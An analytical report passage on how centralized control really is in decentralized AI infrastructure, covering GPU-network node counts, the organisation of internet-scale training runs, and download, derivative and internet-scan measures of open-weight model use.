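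In early 2024 io.net listed more than 500,000 nodes. *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, in Protos, reports that the company's tests first cut this to 120,000 "verified" nodes. People had gamed that count too, and the company settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs, roughly one in forty of the nodes listed. People faked GPUs to collect tokens that io.net was about to hand out to suppliers. The chief executive said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect at one point, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

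Some of the missing machines were genuine. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) explains that owners had to restart and update their software after a security fix, and that machines not yet restarted and updated also dropped out of the count. The true number in April 2024 may have been well above 12,000, but far below half a million.

io.net now tests each machine every hour that it seeks rewards. Solana Compass' *io.net* adds that suppliers must also lock up a deposit, 16,000 of the network's tokens for a server with eight high-end cards, and can lose some of it for faking hardware. This should make a repeat much harder. But io.net itself runs the tests, so everyone now depends on one trusted organisation, as Kwon and colleagues' work would lead one to expect.

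Own Your Mind, a newsletter that reviews decentralized AI projects, reports that io.net has 327,000 verified GPUs in more than 138 countries. It also finds that the company's own servers handle scheduling and verification, so one company controls coordination even though the hardware may well have thousands of owners. Token holders have no vote, according to Solana Compass, and customer payments recorded on the ledger came to only about 3% of what suppliers were paid. Newly issued tokens made up most of the difference.

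The count of 327,000 GPUs is also uncertain. io.net reported delivering 34 million hours of computing by October 2026, or about 104 hours per GPU over the network's whole life. Many of the machines may be new or idle, or the count may include some that have left. Solana Compass notes that no outside auditor has checked io.net's usage figures. It also notes that Render, another GPU network, supplies some of io.net's hardware, so adding the networks' totals would count some machines twice.

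Akash is much smaller. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari, gives averages of 58 active providers and 334 available GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with 84 GPUs in use. Customers can't always rent a GPU that is counted as available. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent several models, including Nvidia's H200, and giving up after a few hours without an offer. That was a single attempt, but registry records can't replace this kind of test.

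None of these sources gives each provider's share of the machines, so the published counts don't show how few providers could hold a majority of the GPUs. For Akash's 58 providers, the number could be anywhere from one, if a single data-centre operator owned most of the GPUs, to 30, if all the providers were the same size.

NodeStake's *Akash* shows that 8 of the blockchain's 90 validators hold half the stake, with an HHI of 0.044. These figures describe control of the blockchain rather than of the GPUs rented through Akash. Validators keep the ledger and vote on upgrades, but they needn't own any of those GPUs. Akash's core team has since chosen to replace the blockchain with Solana, subject to a vote of stakers that was due to close on 2 November 2026. If the stakers approved the change, the 90 validators will lose their role, but the GPUs can stay where they are.

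## Decentralized training runs: who decided what

The GPUs that people rent through Akash or io.net mostly work alone. Training one model on many owners' machines is harder, because the machines have to keep a single set of weights in sync, and conventional methods for doing this need far faster connections than the ordinary internet offers. Since 2024 several companies have tested newer methods and found that they mostly work over ordinary internet connections. The organisers also described how each run worked, so their reports show who made which decisions.

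### Training over a slow connection

In conventional training, each machine has a copy of the model, works through its part of a batch and calculates a correction for every weight. The machines average their corrections before starting the next batch. This averaging is fast inside a data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

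Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer, smaller or both. The best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023 and repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for dozens or hundreds of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, compresses the difference and sends it out.
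4. The sites average these differences and apply the result, which gives them all the same weights again.

In the simplest version, with k sites:

θ_new = θ_old − α × (1/k) × sum of (θ_old − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the model that site i ended up with, and α sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.04, so with α at 1 the new shared value is 0.46.

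*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes two changes that together cut traffic 400-fold. The model's 10 billion weights would normally need 4 bytes each, or 40 gigabytes per exchange. Rounding each number to a single byte cut this to 10 gigabytes, and the sites exchanged only once every 100 steps. At 500 megabits per second, the low end of their connections, sending 10 gigabytes takes 160 seconds, while the 100 steps of training between exchanges took 38 minutes. Sending 40 gigabytes after every step would have added almost 18 hours to those 38 minutes. The real exchanges took a median of 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States and 469 seconds when they also included Europe and Asia. Even then, the machines spent 83% of their time training.

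Covenant-72B compressed its updates much further, using a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues explain in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that a site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the site sends 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The site keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of that to later updates. Psyche exchanges updates after every step, but sends only the positions of the most important components and whether each is positive or negative, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*.

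With these savings, the same amount of computation produces a worse model. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight harmed the model as much as cutting the training computation by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Every site can do the averaging itself, so the arithmetic doesn't need a central server. But someone still has to choose the model, the data and the number of steps, and decide whose updates go into the average.

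### Five runs

Language models are trained on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens on a ledger.

| Run | Weights | Training data | Contributors of computing | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 30 | Approved list |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | 285,000 maths and coding tasks, given to an existing model | Over 800 machines | Open, but only for generating answers |
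| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens, of 20 trillion planned | Not stated | Approved list |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 accounts | Open |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 machines | Open, after automatic checks |

The runs have gone from weak to respectable evidence that decentralized training is feasible. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. That put it between two older Meta models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which were trained on about as much text. When Lidin and colleagues ran the same exam with no worked examples in the prompt, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, Consilience 24.2% and Covenant-72B 67.1%. Consilience's score is no better than chance, although the version tested had been trained on only 6% of the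 planned text. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, and its makers did the testing, but a model trained over the internet by strangers can evidently match a data-centre model from a few years earlier.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a centrally trained model of the same design. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have. Machines joined the 40-day run 669 times and left 607 times without causing it to fail.

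INTELLECT-2 is harder to judge. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model improved on QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from. But Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, for reasons that may be unrelated to decentralization. Prime Intellect was founded on the idea of decentralized training, but evidently doesn't always find it the best way to train a model. Epoch AI notes that the company trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

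### The audit

The next table shows who made each decision. "Organiser" means the company that ran the project, and "not stated" marks a point that the organiser did not specify in its descriptions of the run.

| Decision | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and code | Organiser | Organiser, on top of Alibaba's model | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
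| Data | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
| Training settings | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
| Admission | Approved list | Organiser's server | Approved list | Open registration on Bittensor | Organiser's server |
| Scoring of contributions | None described | Organiser's validators | Randomly chosen participants, who check activity | A validator; operator not stated | Organiser's servers |
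| Merging | All sites together | Organiser | Each participant | Each participant, using the validator's selection | Organiser |
| Checkpoints (saved copies) | Participants; organiser published some | Organiser | Designated participants | Organiser published some; who saved them not stated | Organiser |
| Stopping or restarting | Organiser | Organiser | Automatic pauses; who can override them not stated | Not stated | Organiser |

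The first three rows are the same for every run. The organisers chose what kind of model to build and what it would learn from, and some changed their plans during training. About 80% of the way through INTELLECT-1, the team cut the share of computer code in the data and removed a mathematics collection. When four of the run's twelve sites dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned for a while, so its organisers held one setting steady for 13,500 steps to extend training. Later, when progress slowed, they lowered α from 1 to 0.65. These look like sensible technical decisions, and none of the organisers describes asking the contributors to vote on them.

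The lower rows differ more, and the differences don't closely match the label "open". INTELLECT-1 only accepted participants from an approved list, but its sites merged their updates among themselves. INTELLECT-2 let strangers join but gave them much less to do.

### Open entry, closed training

INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Outsiders' machines downloaded the latest model, generated answers and sent them back. Prime Intellect's own validators checked the work, and its training cluster used the accepted answers to update the weights. A formula assigned problems to each machine based on its address, so nobody could pick the easy ones. If a machine failed the checks, its owner was penalised and the system removed the machine from the pool.

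The outsiders did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, but they couldn't change the weights directly. Jaghouar and colleagues concede that the server assigning the work was a potential single point of failure and say they plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer system. They also chose to send out new weights through trusted relay servers. Security was a good reason to centralize this step, because direct exchange would have revealed participants' internet addresses to each other and exposed them to attacks. The outsiders did receive the whole 62-gigabyte model after each update, so they could have kept a copy.

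Covenant-72B went further and let strangers contribute updates to the weights, so it needed a way to keep out bad ones. A validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying one participant's update. The more the error falls, the better the score. The validator also compares the improvement on text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on random text. An update copied from another participant will probably help no more on the assigned text than on the random text, and whoever submitted it gets a negative score if it helps less. Testing everyone in every round would take too long, so the validator tests a few participants at a time and keeps a running ranking.

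The validator then picks up to 20 updates for everyone to merge. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs included, so around three in ten submissions had no effect on the model. Some of those were faulty or suspicious, and the organisers also kept a few spare participants in case others left. But which updates count as good depends on the text the validator tests them on. If it tested only on English, an update that greatly improved the model's Swahili could lose its place to one that slightly improved its English.

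This kind of scoring also pulls a run towards a single authority. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier test of the method on a model with 1.2 billion weights. When participants' copies of the model drifted apart, the validator had trouble telling a bad update from a good one made for a slightly different model, so everyone needed to stay on the same reference version. A project that trusts its participants can enforce this less strictly.

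Lidin and colleagues don't say who operated the validator or who could have replaced it. They call their figure of 70 participants a lower bound because an account on Bittensor, which Covenant AI has since left, can change hands during a run. But one person can also hold several accounts, so the number of people could be below 70. Not everyone could take part, because each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors.

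### A coordinator with no staff

Psyche instead coordinates training through a program on the Solana blockchain, which keeps the list of participants, supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data, and moves the run from one phase to the next. If too few machines are present, the run waits for more. Randomly chosen participants confirm that others have shared their results, and some participants save checkpoints and upload them to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

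The program can assign batches to machines, which removes an organiser from thousands of routine decisions, but Nous Research still chooses the models and the training data. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a post by LambdaClass, a software firm working on the project, presents Psyche as a way to "distribute control away from a small number of centralized actors". Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes its runs as having "no human intermediary", but it also announces that Nous is moving on from Consilience, and names the models it will train next and the collections of text it is mixing for them.

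In its posts, Nous doesn't say whether anyone holds an upgrade key to the program or can pause a run by hand. At first, it allowed only approved machines on the test network, according to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. This made some sense, because Nous hadn't yet found a practical way to check that a participant had trained honestly. Two participants can train honestly on the same data and get slightly different results, so a strict check would punish honest participants and a loose one would let attackers alter the model a little at a time.

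### Compute without a vote

Most contributors to these runs could influence them only by leaving. The fall in participation changed Covenant-72B's training schedule, and the loss of four sites forced INTELLECT-1 to return to a checkpoint. But Pluralis invites people to apply to help plan future runs, which could let some outsiders influence decisions earlier.

A group that disagrees with an organiser can also take published weights and continue training without it. Prime Intellect made this possible for INTELLECT-1 by releasing the intermediate checkpoints, data and code. The group would still have needed comparable hardware, up to 14 servers with eight high-end GPUs each, and its members would have had to agree on new settings. Covenant AI also released intermediate checkpoints, under a licence that lets others build on them. In both cases, then, the organiser's power to stop the run probably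 mattered less than its power over what the model had already learned.

The runs also relied on outside companies. INTELLECT-1's sites all connected through a private network run with Tailscale's service, and its team used the outputs of Meta's largest Llama model in the final stage of training. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare. The teams could probably have replaced Tailscale or Cloudflare within days or weeks, but either company could have interrupted the work in the meantime.

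### When nobody has the whole model

In the runs so far, each participant needed enough memory for the entire model. Pluralis splits the model across participants, so someone with an ordinary gaming GPU can take part.

Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Each worker's machine held one stage, and several workers held copies of the same stage. A separate computer called a trainer, which held no weights, sent a piece of text to a worker with the first stage and received a set of intermediate numbers. It passed these to a worker with the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculated the error. Corrections travelled back along the same route. Every 20 training steps, workers with the same stage averaged 5% of its weights, choosing a different 5% each time, so that all the weights were averaged within 400 steps. Pluralis also compressed the intermediate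 numbers about a hundredfold so that home internet connections could carry them.

Avraham and colleagues want models to belong to the people who train them. If no participant can copy the weights, the group can charge for using the model and share the income. They also cite work on making the weights impossible to extract, even from a participant's own machine.

But splitting the weights changes what a dissenter can do. When everyone has a full copy, any participant can leave and keep using the model. When the model is split into seven stages, assembling a copy takes at least seven machines, one from each stage. Splitting also makes the model easier to stop. Suppose 70 people each hold one stage, with ten people per stage. The ten who share a stage could halt the model by leaving together, unless someone else had saved their part. If all 70 had full copies, all of them would have to leave.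 Splitting the weights helps a group keep its model from outsiders, but it also makes members depend more on each other and on whoever keeps the checkpoints.

In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's own machines saved the checkpoints, did all the averaging and ran the first and last stages, which were closed to contributors. The company could therefore have assembled the whole model, though no contributor could. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis used its own machines for practical reasons. If a home computer drops out while averaging a stage, everyone loses part of the result, and company machines on fast connections are less likely to drop out.

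Anyone could ask to join, but a server run by Pluralis decided whether to admit them. It could check a machine's memory, connection and software, and it assigned each machine a stage to work on. Pluralis' *Running Agora* lists the current steps, including a Hugging Face login, a speed test and a queue. Each admitted machine gets a digital pass that expires. Pluralis can remove a machine by not renewing its pass, and the other machines will then refuse to connect to it. Avraham and colleagues call this "permissionless", apparently meaning that participants don't need an existing relationship with the company.

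For at least part of the run, the 330 contributed machines also did less of the work than you would expect from their number. In one snapshot of the live dashboard, Pluralis's own machines had 92% of the computing power and contributors' machines had 8%. The snapshot seems to come from early in the run, so the contributors' share may have grown later.

Pluralis' *Overview* sets a more ambitious goal, that training should slow down rather than stop if a government had cloud contracts cancelled. Pluralis-8B couldn't have met this goal without quick changes, because its first and last stages ran in the cloud. According to the same page, defences against hostile participants are still to come. In September 2026, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company tested a 13-billion-weight model in which workers passed data directly to each other instead of through central trainers. This design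 removes one central part but adds a shared store of coordination data.

BlockTrain splits a model into blocks and gives each its own training goal, so that no block has to wait for corrections from the others. The tests in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* were small, and in a shared run with six workers on one physical machine, a coordinator still averaged the updates and assembled the model. The deadline for updates may be a less obvious form of control, because whoever sets it decides which participants are too slow to count, even if registration is open to everyone. In a simulation from the same paper, a deadline that 86% of updates met produced a model as good as one trained with no late updates, while a deadline that only 22% met produced a clearly worse one.

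### A thousandfold gap

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For INTELLECT-1, that is 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²². In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. It also found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

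The 2026 runs show little sign of catching up with the frontier. By the same formula, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for the earlier runs. That is eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out 16 months earlier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have meant an increase of more than 50 times. The actual growth was a little under fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a much bigger one could be announced at any time. But Pluralis-8B used less than half as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis's September test used less than a tenth, so neither is evidence of faster growth.

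Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will be the limit. The harder problem is getting enough hardware. At their peak, Folding@home's volunteers could in theory have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, over 40 times what Covenant-72B used but less than today's frontier training runs use. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, which could buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

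Bitcoin got that much equipment by paying for it, and a training network would probably have to do the same. The network could attract thousands of new contributors this way without giving any of them a say in the data or settings.

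## Download records and internet scans of open-weight models

People can run a published model without a coordinator, so no ledger or organiser's report shows who is running it. Researchers instead count how often people download each model, how many new models they build from it, and how many machines running it are reachable from the internet. These counts are rougher than blockchain records and can differ widely. Estimates of Chinese developers' share of recent downloads range from 17% in one study to 56% in another.

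### Five years of downloads

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, which has recorded downloads since June 2020. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), four of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal weekly logs up to August 2025. They excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of the downloads, about 2.2 billion in all.

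Three of their counting rules affect the results:

- **Repeats.** A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that Hugging Face's logs count at most one download per user, per model, per day.
- **Age.** The main results count a download only if the model was less than a year old. Forgotten software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads a small old model called OPT-125M when its developers run their tests.
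- **Credit.** A download of an adapted model can count for whoever uploaded it or for the maker of the original. When they credit the original, Longpre and colleagues follow each model's listed parents back to the start of the chain.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, and the 100 largest developers had over 90%. In early 2021, the HHI was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries, which is as concentrated as if downloads were split equally among three developers or fewer than two countries. (The paper lists the two figures in the opposite order. They are switched here because grouping developers by country can't lower the index.) Most of these downloads were of small models that turn text into numbers so software can search or sort it.

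Concentration fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that hobbyists adapted to thousands of artistic styles. The share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50%. This calculation credits each adaptation to the developer of the original model, so the change didn't come simply from counting adaptations as their uploaders' work. However, uploaders who listed no original model got the credit themselves, so the real change may have been smaller.

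In 2025 concentration began to rise again, mainly because of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. In the revised paper, the rise also appears when the age limit for models is six months instead of one year. Removing the limit fills the recent years with old models.

The rise in concentration started from a low level. In the year to August 2025, the ten most-downloaded accounts received 53% of downloads, and it took the top nine to reach a majority. Their published shares imply an HHI of about 0.05, which is what roughly 20 developers with equal shares would produce.

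Some widely quoted figures make downloads look far more concentrated. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models, which are 0.01% of all models. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues report the same 49.6% for a sample that combines the top 200 models from each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models.

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a later Hugging Face report, states that 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads. Much like the 92 empty accounts in the earlier example, these rarely downloaded models make the distribution look extremely unequal but don't show how many developers made the popular ones.

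### The people who repackage models

The lmstudio-community account had 16.4% of downloads in the year to August 2025, more than any other account. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen had 4.6%. lmstudio-community publishes models trained by other developers in a form that works with LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Longpre and colleagues report that it and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together made up over 22% of recent downloads.

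Much of this work is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary gaming GPU. Whoever does the conversion decides which models are easy to run at home and could tamper with the weights before uploading them.

Repackagers have less power than the cloud providers Longpre and colleagues compare them to. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but a repackager can do nothing to a file that someone has already downloaded. Repackagers are also easy to replace, because many people already know how to do the job. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a popular format for personal computers, and Qwen had made only 54 of them.

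Repackaging matters more for measurement because it hides who made the original model. If every download from the three repackagers were really of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's share would rise from 9.6% to 34%, and the HHI from about 0.05 to about 0.13. The true HHI is probably between those two values, still well below the 0.3 of 2021.

### Seventeen percent or fifty-six

In the same year, Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, find a much bigger Chinese lead. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and assigned each to China, the United States or Europe. From November 2023 to March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, or 56%. (They also give a total of "over 3 billion", but the three regions add up to 2.04 billion.)

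Two other counts help explain the difference. A public dashboard accompanies Longpre and colleagues' study, but the dashboard's data include repeated downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces the dashboard's table for 2025, which puts China's share at 44.2%. Hugging Face's spring report puts it at 41% for the past year.

| Count | Period | Repeated downloads | Models | China's share |
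|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | At most one per user, model and day | All types, under a year old | 17.1% |
| Their public dashboard | 2025 | Included | All types, under a year old | 44.2% |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Included, after removal of some early spikes | About 1,500 language models | 56% |

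Repeat downloads seem to matter most. The dashboard counts 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues count for the whole world over five years. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) explains that a user may download a model again to reuse it, or many times to push up its count. Small models are especially prone to repeats because automated systems often load them for tests, and Qwen publishes many small models. Its smaller Qwen2.5 models alone had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. With repeats removed, larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better. However, the periods differ by a few months, so repeats may not explain the whole jump from 17% to 44%.

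Most of the remaining difference comes from uploads that aren't assigned to a country. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 57.6% of recent downloads. A download of lmstudio-community's copy of DeepSeek-R1, for example, counts toward an international group rather than China. Lambert and Brand track the original developers' models, nearly all of which are assigned to a country. Excluding uploads without a country raises China's share from 17% to 40% in the paper's ranking, and from 44% to 56% on the dashboard. The exact match with Lambert and Brand's 56% is partly coincidence, since they cover a longer period and only language models.

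The 17% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often people get recent models directly from Chinese organisations. The 56% is closer to China's share of the language models that people build on, although repeats inflate it. The country is often the wrong unit for measuring effective control. Alibaba and DeepSeek are competing companies, and adding their shares together makes sense only when asking what the Chinese government could order both of them to do.

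### Models built on other models

Publishing a derivative model takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that people depend on the original. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads and leave out copies merely converted for home computers.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was 11%. The February shares give a Nakamoto coefficient of 1 and an HHI of about 0.5, the same as if two developers had equal shares. Qwen's share may have been unusually high that month because Alibaba released Qwen3.5, but it had been at least 40% since May 2025.

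Leaders can also lose their place quickly. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Eight months later Meta led with 44%, and Qwen later overtook Meta. Hugging Face cites research that found people stay engaged with an open model for only about six weeks on average. A Nakamoto coefficient of 1 is less worrying when the one party changes every year or so.

People can switch this quickly only if someone else keeps publishing good models, and the largest models have fewer alternatives. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among the tracked models with more than 250 billion weights, while Qwen has 44% among those with fewer than 10 billion. According to The AI Wire, most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the developers of those American models would have to find newer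 base models elsewhere.

Rebuilding a model independently is also becoming harder. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues checked by hand, those with published training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without the data, people can still fine-tune a model, but they can't repeat the original training with different choices.

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. It puts Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so the growth didn't depend only on new releases.

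Google looks much stronger here than in Lambert and Brand's monthly figures, where its Gemma models had about 10% of new derivatives. The August figures are cumulative and probably include descendants of older Google models that Lambert and Brand don't track. The third-largest source, ahead of Meta, is Unsloth, a community account that repackages models. Many of its models are versions of Qwen, so tracing every derivative back to its original model would raise Qwen's count.

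The number of Qwen derivatives also varies by source. Hugging Face's spring report counts more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). All of these counts show that Qwen is very popular, but the differences between them don't measure its growth.

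### What a download shows about use

A download shows that a person or a program fetched a file. Suppose a bank downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers' questions, while a student's test program downloads a different model every day for a month and never asks any of them a question. Longpre and colleagues' method would record one download for the bank and about 30 for the student.

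Programs make a growing share of the requests. Hugging Face reports that coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, have made tens of millions of requests to its site. Some of these are searches or uploads, but an agent can also download a model that no person has chosen.

Raw counts therefore favour small models that other software uses as a component. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing texts, had the largest share of their downloads, at 9.1%. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most-downloaded models dates from 2026, and that models with under a billion weights have 83% of all-time downloads, compared with 1% for those with over 100 billion. One copy of a very large model can serve far more people than a thousand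 copies of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 that run only in software tests.

Some downloads also happen outside Hugging Face, on platforms such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and a cumulative total of over 3 billion across all platforms, including ModelScope. Rai had described the 3 billion as downloads from the past six months.

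OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies that host models, offers more direct evidence of use. It measures how many tokens of text each model handles, and gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most-used open models each month. Within that group, Chinese models' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released the month before.

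Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use all follow the same trend as downloads. This is true of countries but much less so of companies. Qwen and Meta together have about 70% of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked, while a different pair, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, had 58% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026. The pairs differ partly because the download figures are cumulative while the token figures cover a single month. People are also more likely to pay a host for a large model, and to download a small one and run it themselves.

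OpenRouter has its own biases. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because it has a limited set of users and models, and attracts people who want models they can't easily get from another online service. The top-ten list also leaves out less-used models. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because none of its models made the list, but people may still have been using them. Open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, up from about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*.

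The bigger problem for measuring control is that these shares are grouped by the model's developer. A developer can't necessarily stop a request, since a customer may be using DeepSeek's weights on servers that DeepSeek doesn't run. To calculate how few companies could cut customers off, we would need each host's share of the requests.

### 175,108 exposed machines

Internet scans can show where some open-weight models run. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, a security research group, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find machines whose owners had exposed Ollama this way, on purpose or by accident.

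SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The 13% of machines seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of observations, while the 36% seen only once accounted for less than 1%.

An observation records only that a machine was reachable when the scanner checked. A busy server and an idle one would produce the same count if both were always on, so 13% of the machines did not necessarily do 76% of the AI work. The total of 175,108 is a poor estimate of how many machines were available at any one time. About 23,000 formed a lasting core, and some of the machines that appeared only once may have been home computers already counted under a different internet address.

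The machines are spread over 4,032 separately run networks. Fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, host 56% of them. Under a different classification, 32% are with the biggest cloud companies and 32% are on telecom and home connections. SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16 to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. No single hosting company could switch off all the machines, although a big cloud company could switch off a large share.

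The models are much less varied. Llama came first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, machines or the number of days each machine was online. This agreement makes the ranking more believable, because neither the machines that were online briefly nor the always-on servers are producing it alone. The ranking doesn't include the three families' shares, so it isn't enough to calculate a Nakamoto coefficient.

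Llama ranks first even though Qwen has many more new derivatives. This is probably partly because people keep models they have already installed, so the machines reflect choices made over several years. The labels may also split one company's models. If "Qwen2" leaves out Qwen3, for example, Alibaba's total share would be larger than the second-placed family's.

The scans found a compression format called Q4_K_M on 48% of the machines, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the compressed versions they found. Q4_K_M was the most common format on university networks, large clouds, small hosting companies and home connections alike, mostly because it lets a useful model fit into limited memory.

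SentinelLABS sums this up as "distribution is decentralized, but dependency is centralized". Thousands of owners decide whether their machines stay on, but most rely on models from a few companies. The description is accurate if "dependency" means influence rather than control. Meta can't switch off these copies of Llama, but any weakness it left in them is already on many machines.

Likewise, nobody can use the Q4_K_M compression format to control the machines that have it, but a flaw in how software handles models in that format could affect nearly half of them at once. Ethereum's shared software poses a similar risk, and bugs in two programs stopped that network from finalizing blocks. But each separately owned Ollama machine would have to be attacked or fail on its own, because the machines don't need each other's agreement to keep working.

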